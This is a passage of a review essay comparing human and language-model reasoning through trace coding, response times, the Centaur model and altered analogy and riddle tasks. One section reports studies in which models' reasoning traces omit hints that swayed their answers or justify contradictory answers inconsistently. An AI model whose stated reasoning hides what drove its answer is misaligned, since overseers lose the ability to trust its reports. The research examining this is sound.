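Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, applied one coding scheme to both people and models. They drew 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as checking a step, working backward from the goal, and assessing one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 marked where each element occurred in a trace and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The full collection has about 192,000 traces from 18 models. The direct comparison covers 30 problems and uses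 1,346 think-aloud reports from people and 450 traces from 15 open-weight models.

The models used every element that people used. After an adjustment for trace length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Part of this difference may come from comparing speech with writing, because people thinking aloud tend to leave out well-practiced steps. Awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own abilities were more common in the human reports, and the researchers see such monitoring as a central difference between people and models.

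The difference in self-awareness may partly reflect success rates. Judging from the published averages, people solved about four in ten problems and the models about eight in ten. People showed more self-awareness when they went wrong, for example by saying that they were bad at this type of problem. Among correct solutions, the models' average self-awareness score was slightly higher than people's (0.87 compared with 0.82). Comparing solvers without separating right and wrong answers can therefore make a difference in accuracy look like a difference in how they reason. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 judged the answers and, for problems without a definite answer, used a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference, which may have favored the models.

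Logical coherence showed a clearer difference. People's average score was 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while the models' score fell by only 0.18, from 1.94. Li and colleagues suggest that a person's report becomes incoherent because the underlying reasoning has failed, whereas a model may write consistent text by default. Another possibility is that the model reasoned coherently from a mistaken assumption. The models' score for checking individual steps did fall sharply, from 0.79 in correct traces to 0.21 in incorrect ones, a larger drop than in people (0.55 to 0.32).

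Of the 30 problems, ten were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten asked for an analysis of a complicated case. None asked solvers to find a rule from examples. Diagnosis is inductive in the broad sense, but it is quite different from extending a property from cats to lions. In one diagnosis problem, solvers had to explain why a friend who is attentive in person takes a day or two to answer messages. None of these coding studies compared think-aloud reports with model traces on problems that require finding a rule, so they provide only indirect evidence about such reasoning.

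In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether a model can produce a convincing think-aloud report when asked. They used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software, and told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the problem and worked through a multi-step solution. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks even more coherent, and so less like the students' in this respect.

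GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. Its average estimate was 69%, or 83% when it had more information. The model was imitating students, so the study doesn't show how it solves chemistry problems itself, and the task wasn't inductive. But the study does show that a model can badly misrepresent how people think aloud, so researchers should not use simulated reports in place of human ones. Borchers and colleagues suggest training models on real think-aloud data to make the imitations more realistic. Such training might add a student's hesitation and self-doubt to the imitations without changing how the model reaches answers.

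### Why a trace may not explain the answer

The central objection to trace coding is that models learn to write traces partly from solutions that people wrote, so we should expect the traces to look human whether or not the written steps produce the answer. A coder might find the same steps in the same order in people and models, even if the model's answer depended on something it never wrote down. The comparison supports a claim about how models reason only if the traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answers.

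Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that the user favors it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

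Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using six types of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, averaging 54% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. So a finding that one model's traces are faithful may not hold for another model, or even for another influence on the same model.

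These rates, like the categories of rules, depend on how researchers code the traces. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The models in the ConceptARC study stated their rules in their final answers, so those rules may have left out influences that the traces would have shown.

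Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without using a hint. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question in a separate conversation. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses, and in the example shown, its reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time, the reason in the example was that such a comparison isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable, but the model can't have been applying one standard to both questions.

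The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model gave mostly the same answer to both questions and the errors fit a general preference for yes or no on that kind of question. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace. They acknowledge that different wording might make a model recall different facts, which could produce some of these inconsistencies without a hidden preference for one answer.

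The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible with the results with hints. The hint experiments measure how often a model mentions a hint, counting only cases in which the hint influenced its answer. The reversed questions test for one kind of contradiction in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that consistent behavior is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could answer consistently for reasons it never states.

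Neither study used induction problems, but researchers could adapt both methods. For property induction, they could ask whether the argument from robins to sparrows is stronger than the argument from robins to geese, then swap the two arguments and ask again. If a model says yes both times and cites similarity both times, similarity can't have determined its answers. For rule learning, researchers could plant an irrelevant mark on the correct option. If the mark changes the answer and the trace mentions only the rule, the trace omits part of the explanation.

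### Testing whether the stated reasoning matters

A more direct check is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. The answers depended on the traces much more on some tasks than on others, so researchers who want to rely on traces from induction problems should run these checks on such problems.

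Suppose a model's trace for the earlier puzzle concludes that the top and bottom shapes disappear. The researcher changes this to "the leftmost and rightmost shapes" and lets the model continue. If the model removes the leftmost and rightmost shapes, its answer depends on that part of the trace. If it still removes the top and bottom ones, it may have settled on the rule without needing the text, or it may have gone back to the examples and corrected the edited rule, so the researcher has to read the rest of the trace. The researcher can also cut the trace off before it states any rule. If the model still produces the right grid, it didn't need to write the rule out.

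Even when a model's reasoning trace clearly affects its answer, it may not do so the way a person's reasoning would. Checking for this effect is also hard with the many leading models whose developers don't publish raw traces.

A stated rule is easier to test because it makes predictions. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge. This excludes the possibility that the rules were usually unrelated to the answers. But the intended rule will match any correct grid, however the model produced it. A match is also weak evidence in the "wudsy" task, where GPT-4 may have followed the rule it had just written.

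A better test uses new grids on which the candidate rules give different answers. For the puzzle about top and bottom objects, the researcher could draw a grid whose top and bottom shapes are the largest. The intended rule removes those two shapes, while Gemini's rule removes the two smallest. The model should solve the new grid in a separate conversation, without stating a rule, so that a rule it has written can't influence its answer. Because the rules vary between runs, the researcher needs many runs of both the original puzzle and the new grid. If 60% of the stated rules are the intended one and 40% are Gemini's, about 60% of the answers to the new grid should remove the top and bottom shapes. If nearly all of them do, counting the stated rules underestimates how often the model uses the intended concept.

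### Human reports are imperfect too

People's reports don't give direct access to their reasoning either. Wurgaft and colleagues dropped 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings, which contained nothing relevant to the task even though software reminded participants to keep talking. In the ConceptARC data, nearly a fifth of the rules people gave for correct answers were unusable. People also sometimes explain a choice with a plausible reason that didn't influence it. A model that acknowledges a hint 60% of the time may do no worse than a person would, but the hint experiments had no human participants.

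Researchers should therefore apply the same checks to people wherever they can. They can't edit a person's thoughts halfway through a problem, but they can ask people to state a rule for one set of grids and then solve new ones. Half of the participants could solve the new grids before stating the rule, so that they aren't just following what they wrote. If people's stated rules predict 85% of their new answers and the model's predict 80%, the two sets of reports are about equally trustworthy, and a difference between the stated rules probably reflects a difference in how people and the model solve the puzzles. If the model's rules predict only 50%, coding them mostly shows how the model describes its solutions.

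## Whether matching effort or choices shows a shared process

Stated rules and traces may misdescribe the reasoning behind an answer. Researchers can avoid relying on them by measuring how long people and models work on each problem, or by testing how well a model predicts what people choose. Models have matched people closely on both measures, and some researchers take this as a sign that models and people work in a similar way.

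### Trace length and response time

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people's problem-solving times with the amount of text reasoning models wrote before answering. They measured the text in tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time) rather than seconds, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, and they repeated the analysis with five other models.

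The table lists the seven tasks. The figures for the grid puzzles come from *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), and the others come from *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026).

| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 people for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | (same people) |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
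| Relations (A exceeds B, B exceeds C) | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgments about short stories | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC grid puzzles | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within a task, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57. Between tasks, it was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven points, one average per task, and the tasks range from short sums to puzzles that can take minutes. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and models, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025).

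Only the ARC puzzles require finding a rule from examples. The stories require physical and social inferences, which are inductive in a broader sense, while the other five tasks are deductive. The match on ARC is fairly weak. Wang reanalyzed the data and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 across puzzles for five reasoning models. The four models with the most scored answers solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles, so their trace lengths mostly measure how long they continued before giving a wrong answer.

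De Varda and Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that the match shows one way reasoning models think like humans. They did not claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and they still want to know whether the models' representations resemble the brain's.

### How difficulty alone can produce a match

Suppose Ana and Ben solve puzzles in which several cards each show a few symbols, and exactly one symbol appears on every card. Ana compares each card with every other card and looks for the symbol that all the pairs share. Ben reads the cards one at a time, keeps a list of the symbols that have appeared on every card so far, and stops when only one is left, which in these puzzles happens at the last card.

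| Number of cards | Ana's comparisons | Cards Ben reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |

The correlation between Ana's and Ben's steps is 0.98, although Ana never keeps a list and Ben never compares pairs. Both need more steps when there are more cards. If every puzzle had eight cards, each person would always take the same number of steps, so no correlation could be calculated.

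In real experiments, many features of a problem, such as its length or how many possibilities it leaves open, can have the same effect as the number of cards. Almost any competent solver will work longer when these increase. The correlation also depends on which problems the researcher includes. A mix of very easy and very hard problems will usually produce a higher correlation than a set of about equally hard problems, even if neither solver changes its method.

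### The critics' letters and the replies

PNAS, which published de Varda and colleagues' paper, printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply. As Hu and Wang summarize them, Marin Dujmović compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car, whose behavior can be correlated although their mechanisms differ. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is worth explaining, and that it concerns what the problems demand of a sensible solver, not the steps the solver takes. On this reading, they are making a response-pattern claim about effort. The case of Ana and Ben doesn't contradict that claim, but it shows why a response-pattern claim can't establish a process claim.

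Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace's length can track effort even if the trace isn't faithful, and that people's spoken reports aren't a transparent record of thought either. This seems right, but it also means that we can learn little from the trace's length about what the effort consists of.

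In the third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) reported new tests of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They changed the model's reasoning setting and, in one condition, removed its reasoning trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. On 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, although people took longer over the double-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models on examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern without allocating more computation to harder problems.

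The accuracy result is less damaging than it first appears. Wang reports that the reasoning models in de Varda and colleagues' data already got nearly all the arithmetic right, which left little room for improvement. A person told to spend twice as long on 7 + 5 would not do better either. The trace can matter on harder problems, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* found that a higher reasoning setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of its items.

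The sums are also a small sample. Hu and Wang tested two gpt-oss models on easier and harder versions of the full arithmetic set, such as adding two numbers or three. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but almost any method of adding would produce that result. The effect of carrying is more specific, because carrying slows people down when sums are in digits but has no clear effect when they are in words. The larger gpt-oss model also wrote significantly more for digit sums that involved carrying, but the effect was not significant for the two models together.

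Imitation of longer solutions doesn't seem to explain the whole match. Many reasoning models are also rewarded for correct answers during training, which can affect how much they write. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment by Hu and others on models trained only to imitate the traces of a reward-trained model. These models wrote similar-looking traces, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Imitation may still explain the remaining correlation.

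### Controlling or changing the difficulty

If longer problems take people longer to read and also lead models to write more, length alone could make human and model effort match. *Thinking effort aligns* therefore controlled for prompt length. Its 120 participants read how a story began and ended, then chose which of two events better explained the change. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the ending is "They had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

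This kind of reasoning, called abduction, has no standard forms that a model could learn to recognize as hard. People took longer on longer items, with a correlation of 0.67 between item length and response time. With item length controlled for, the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning trace and people's response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for about 35% of the variation that could be explained given the noise in the human data.

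DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training to write reasoning traces, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the match may therefore come from something language models share more generally, such as a tendency to write more about ambiguous stories. The absence of standard forms doesn't rule this out, because a model can learn which stories are ambiguous without searching through explanations as a person might.

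Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, went further and manipulated the difficulty. 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice was easy if only one post contained a severe slur, but if both contained the same slur, people had to consider other details, such as the topic and the replies. The posts in a pair were similar in length whatever their language, and no choice had an objectively correct answer.

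People took about 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and six reasoning models wrote between 51% and 306% more. This is good evidence that difficulty causes more effort in both, but it doesn't identify the process. A solver that considers one feature at a time and stops when a feature settles the question would take longer over similar posts, and so would one that considers all the features together until one post is clearly worse.

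In this experiment, the correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but it rose to 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual response times, but it also removes every difference between pairs with the same combination of slurs, where the two processes might have differed. The correlation of 0.97 between tasks has the same limitation.

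### Changing the model's reasoning budget

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how much reasoning a model is allowed. They ran two gpt-oss models on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC, with the reasoning setting at low, medium and high. The match with people was almost the same at each setting, with between-task correlations of 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only limits the total.

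However, the models' traces were about equally long at the low and high settings on arithmetic, and differed only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang say in their method description that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting did not alter trace length. By that standard, the experiment can't show that the match holds when effort really changes. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, only slightly favoring no effect.

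Wang proposes a better experiment to test whether a model's effort is useful. A researcher would give each run of the model on a problem a random token limit, have the model answer when it reached the limit, and collect many answers at each limit. If accuracy rises with the limit, the additional text helps. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep getting longer, much of the additional text doesn't help. Giving people a deadline could provide a rough comparison.

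### Long attempts that succeed and long attempts that fail

A correlation across problems can also hide a difference in how people and models persist. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas in the pooled data from reasoning models, successful traces were about 21% shorter.

A plausible explanation is that some people gave up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Controlling for the number of changes roughly halved the difference between people's successful and failed attempts. But the models seem to have kept writing when they were making no progress. Their failed ARC traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of comparable length.

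This doesn't show that one model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same puzzle. The data contain a single attempt per model and puzzle, so Wang had to compare different models. Repetitive loops might also explain some of the long failed traces. The models always chose the most probable next token, and *Thinking effort aligns* found that this can send a model into long loops. *Thinking effort aligns* also let three models vary their word choices and averaged many runs, which improved the match with people, significantly for two of the models.

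The direction of the difference also varied by task. On the stories, it was the same as on ARC, although the result for people was not statistically significant. On the problems about relations, successful attempts were longer in both groups when Wang analyzed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Response times measure effort but not what a solver decides. The largest attempt to match people's decisions is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person chose and what happened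 next. They then fine-tuned Llama to predict the choices, adjusting a set of added weights equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original weights.

The researchers fine-tuned Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically assigned the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

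Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a familiar learning task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options, while the closest training experiments offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did in all three.

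The size of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models is harder to judge in these tests. In the experiment with three options, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. Assigning equal probability to each option would score ln 3, or about 1.10, so the cognitive model was barely better than guessing. Binz and colleagues had taken its settings from an experiment with two options, and the model did not transfer well. The logical reasoning test had no cognitive model for comparison.

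Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's uncertainty to predict response times, on the principle that people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. A statistical model using this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's. Centaur's uncertainty does not account for all of the 87%, because the statistical model separately fits stable differences, such as some people being slower than others.

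"A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition" describes Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate behavior in any experiment that can be put into words. The paper does not say that Centaur is already a theory of the mind, and it describes turning the model into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

### Regularities in earlier answers

A person's next choice can be easy to predict from their previous choices for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and picks the same one as last time on 80% of turns. Always predicting a repeat will be right 80% of the time, without using any information about what the machines pay or why the person stays with one.

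Binz and colleagues recognized part of this problem and ran a harder test, in which Centaur had to continue from its own choices instead of a person's. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 compared with 52.8). In the spaceship task, some people plan which ship will take them to a good planet, some repeat choices that recently brought a reward, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar spread of strategies.

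Centaur no longer had a person's answers to repeat in these simulations, so it is unlikely that it only repeats the last answer. But it could still have learned the typical course of a session from the thousands of sessions in its training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which scores Centaur on criteria for interpreting AI performance, treats the spread of strategies as evidence about error patterns, because any move away from planning in that task is a mistake. The paper also credits Centaur with covering inductive reasoning, based on the experiments in Psych-101. But Centaur was trained on human answers to those experiments, so this coverage is weak evidence that it reasons inductively as people do.

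Experiments less similar to the training data are a better check. In *CogGym*, Centaur matched human answers on text experiments somewhat less well than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B did. Yet fine-tuning on Psych-101 had helped in all the new experiments that Binz and colleagues chose. *CogGym* covers different kinds of judgment and scores the models differently, so both results can be right, but they suggest that Centaur's success depends on how similar a new experiment is to its training data.

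### Behavior that no person could produce

Vankov and colleagues cite a test by Jeffrey Bowers and others in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly in a digit-span task. The digits were presumably still in the prompt, as in *CogBattery*, but that justifies the result less well for Centaur, which is meant to predict what people do. A good simulation of a person who hears 256 digits should fail to repeat them, even when the prompt contains them.

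This test contradicts the broad claim about any experiment that can be put into words, though it doesn't undo Centaur's successes elsewhere. It also suggests a difference in process. People make errors on long lists because their memory is limited. If Centaur makes humanlike errors on other memory tasks without a similar limit, it must do so in some other way, for example by having learned how often people get such items wrong.

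### Whether prediction explains anything

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior "sans cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms for how people think. The same approach could fit data from any source, human or not, so its success with human data does not show that it captures anything about cognition.

Binz and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer to this objection. In one experiment, participants predicted what either other people or an artificial player would do in economic games. Centaur did much better at predicting people (64%) than artificial players (35%), as the original participants had. So Centaur, with its current training, does not fit everything equally well. But the objection is about the method, and if someone fine-tuned Llama on the choices of artificial players, it might well learn to predict them too.

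Their main defense is a case study of how Centaur can help build a theory. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and compared its fit with Centaur's using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes additional settings and is better when lower. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

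Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. They replaced the formula's strict tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula scored 71.7.

Centaur was useful here because it showed which choices were predictable, and it could do this even if it didn't make its predictions the way people make choices. The result also illustrates the critics' point. A one-line formula and a 70-billion-parameter network predicted these choices equally well, although they work very differently, so fit alone can't show which of them, if either, resembles what people did.

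### What to add to a match

In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that researchers who compare networks with people often neglect severe testing. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about their paper, gives the basic requirement: data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in the claim. Ana and Ben's correlation fails this requirement because any two solvers that need more steps for more cards would have produced a high correlation.

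A match becomes evidence for a process claim when the researcher names a rival process that would also have produced it, then creates a situation in which the two processes lead to different results. For the card puzzles, the researcher could reorder eight cards so that the first two share only one symbol. Ben would stop after two cards, while Ana would still make 28 comparisons. If another person's time fell sharply after the change, that person is probably working more like Ben than like Ana.

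The same method applies to trace length in induction. For example, a rule might turn 2 into 4, 3 into 5 and 6 into 8. Someone who sees 2 become 4 first may think of doubling or squaring and have to abandon that idea. Someone who sees 3 become 5 first is more likely to think of adding two immediately. A solver that revises one hypothesis at a time should therefore need more effort when 2 comes first. A solver that writes more whenever a set of examples looks hard as a whole should need about the same effort in either order, since the examples are identical. The researcher should reveal the examples one at a time so that their order can affect both people and models.

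Suppose people take 20% longer when 2 comes first, but a model's traces are equally long in both orders. The model could still correlate highly with people across a hundred different rules, but revising hypotheses would not be the reason. If its traces also became longer, that rival explanation would be less plausible. The researcher would then have to consider other explanations, such as a learned habit of writing more after a false start, and use limits like Wang's to check whether the extra text improves the answers.

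For a model like Centaur, the alternative explanation to test is that it only continues the pattern in earlier choices. Suppose a participant has learned to put red shapes in group A and blue shapes in group B. The experimenter then says that the two labels have switched for the rest of the session. A person who understands the change will put the next red shape in group B, but a predictor that only continues the earlier choices will predict A, even if it had predicted every choice correctly until then.

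## Altering the problems and examining the model's internals

A model may match people only on the particular problems in the test. Researchers can check this by changing the problems and seeing whether the answers change as an account of the solver's reasoning predicts. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also alter its internal computations as it solves the problems.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

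Suppose a puzzle shows rows of shapes in which the largest shape moves to the end, and in every example the largest shape is red. One solver has learned to move the largest shape, and another has learned to move the red one. A researcher can tell them apart by changing only the colors in a new row, so that a small shape is the red one. This shouldn't affect the solver that goes by size, but the solver that goes by color will move the wrong shape. The researcher can also keep the colors and change which shape is largest, which should change only the size-based solver's answer.

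People have to take the altered version too, since a change can make a problem harder for anyone. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, this looks like a weakness, but if people's accuracy falls by the same amount, the drop is no evidence that the model reasons differently from them. What matters is the difference between the two changes:

(model altered − model original) − (people altered − people original)

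This figure is hard to interpret if either group starts near 0% or 100% accuracy, because a solver that already fails almost every problem can't get much worse. A difference of zero can also hide a mismatch, since the change may have made some problems harder for people and others harder for the model.

### GPT-3 and the altered alphabets

The best-known dispute about altered problems concerns letter-string analogies, the letter puzzles mentioned earlier. If d e f g becomes d e f h, most people say that p q r s should become p q r t, because they see that the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. Someone could also answer p q r h, reasoning that the last letter becomes h, so "correct" here means the answer people usually prefer.

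Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to 57 students and to a version of GPT-3 from the same year. GPT-3 did better on average. Its accuracy across problem types correlated with the students' at 0.7, which supports a response-pattern claim about difficulty. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without specific training.

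Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suggested another explanation. Training text may contain few solutions to the problems that people find hard, so a model that depends on similar text would do badly on the same problems. To test GPT-3 on less familiar material, they put the alphabet in a random order and printed the new order above each problem. In an alphabet that begins m r b t k w, for example, if m r b changes to m r t, then b t k should change to b t w. They also used steps of two letters instead of one.

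The 121 students who took these versions did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem. It stayed higher on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, where the solver can build the answer from letters already in the problem.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with an ordered list of symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed fairly constant across alphabets and averaged 75%. The models' accuracy fell, most with symbols, and averaged 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. On the hardest problems, which combined several complications such as reversed order and doubled letters, both people and models did badly with every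 alphabet, so those results revealed little about the effect of changing it.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered Webb and colleagues' digit grids, in which the solver fills in a missing cell. The table shows accuracy on the original grids, grids with the missing cell in a random place instead of at the end, and grids with symbols instead of digits.

| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
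| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models looked better than people on the original grids, but moving the gap lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points and raised people's by about 6. GPT-4 located the gap correctly in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it hadn't misread the format. It may have relied on the answer being the natural continuation of the text, which is true only when the gap comes last. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to people or models, so unfamiliar characters aren't always an obstacle.

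### Whether counting was the obstacle

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed the models' low scores on difficulty with counting. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often used code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and it did about as well as people. It did equally well on a newly invented alphabet, so it can't have remembered the published problems.

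Ten of the problems asked GPT-4 to extend a sequence with a step of two letters. It solved only one, which was also the only one where it used code to measure the step. This supports the counting explanation. But the overall comparison between GPT-4 with and without code is weaker than it looks, because only the version with code could write out its reasoning before answering, and that may explain some of the improvement. Webb and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't need to run code to count the items in a list, so the result is better evidence of competence than of a human-like process.

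Lewis and Mitchell object that solving these problems requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that a letter is the twenty-first in the list. When they asked GPT-4 directly, it named the next letter correctly every time, even for letters they had moved, and the previous letter 97% of the time. If a model can find the next letter when asked but not when an analogy calls for it, its difficulty seems to be more with analogy than with counting. This argument is less convincing for steps of two letters, which require some counting.

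In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models on short problems using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
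| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o nearly matched the adults with Latin letters but did worse than the children with symbols. In a separate check, Stevenson and colleagues asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly at this with symbols, so difficulty in finding positions may explain much of its drop. Claude 3.5 did well on the check with all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Depending on the model, between 5% and 21% of answers copied the change literally, like p q r h in the example above, which adults and children never did.

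These results are dated, because the models in this table are from 2024 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They appear to be the newest models in a published letter-string comparison with people. Even then, results depended on the task. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes a study in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies between words and strings of symbols, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B did not. A current reasoning model can write out the new alphabet step by step or run code, as GPT-4 did in Webb and colleagues' reply, so it might well solve nearly all of the letter-string problems. That would support the accuracy claim, but it would not show that the model maps one alphabet onto another as a child does.

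### Riddles without the trick

More recent models also react differently from people when someone changes a familiar problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the ordinary answer is right.

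Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones, while the 100 human participants averaged 51% and 81%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% for the models and 66% for people, so a test of the accuracy claim that pooled both kinds of riddle would have hidden the difference.

Memorization seems to explain part of the pattern in the models' results. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorized well, but less likely to solve its altered version.

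However, each person answered three riddles and three altered ones in random order and could notice that some had no trick, while the models saw each problem in a separate conversation. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was affected much less than the others. Riddles don't require finding a rule from examples, so the study is better evidence about how models recognize a type of problem than about induction.

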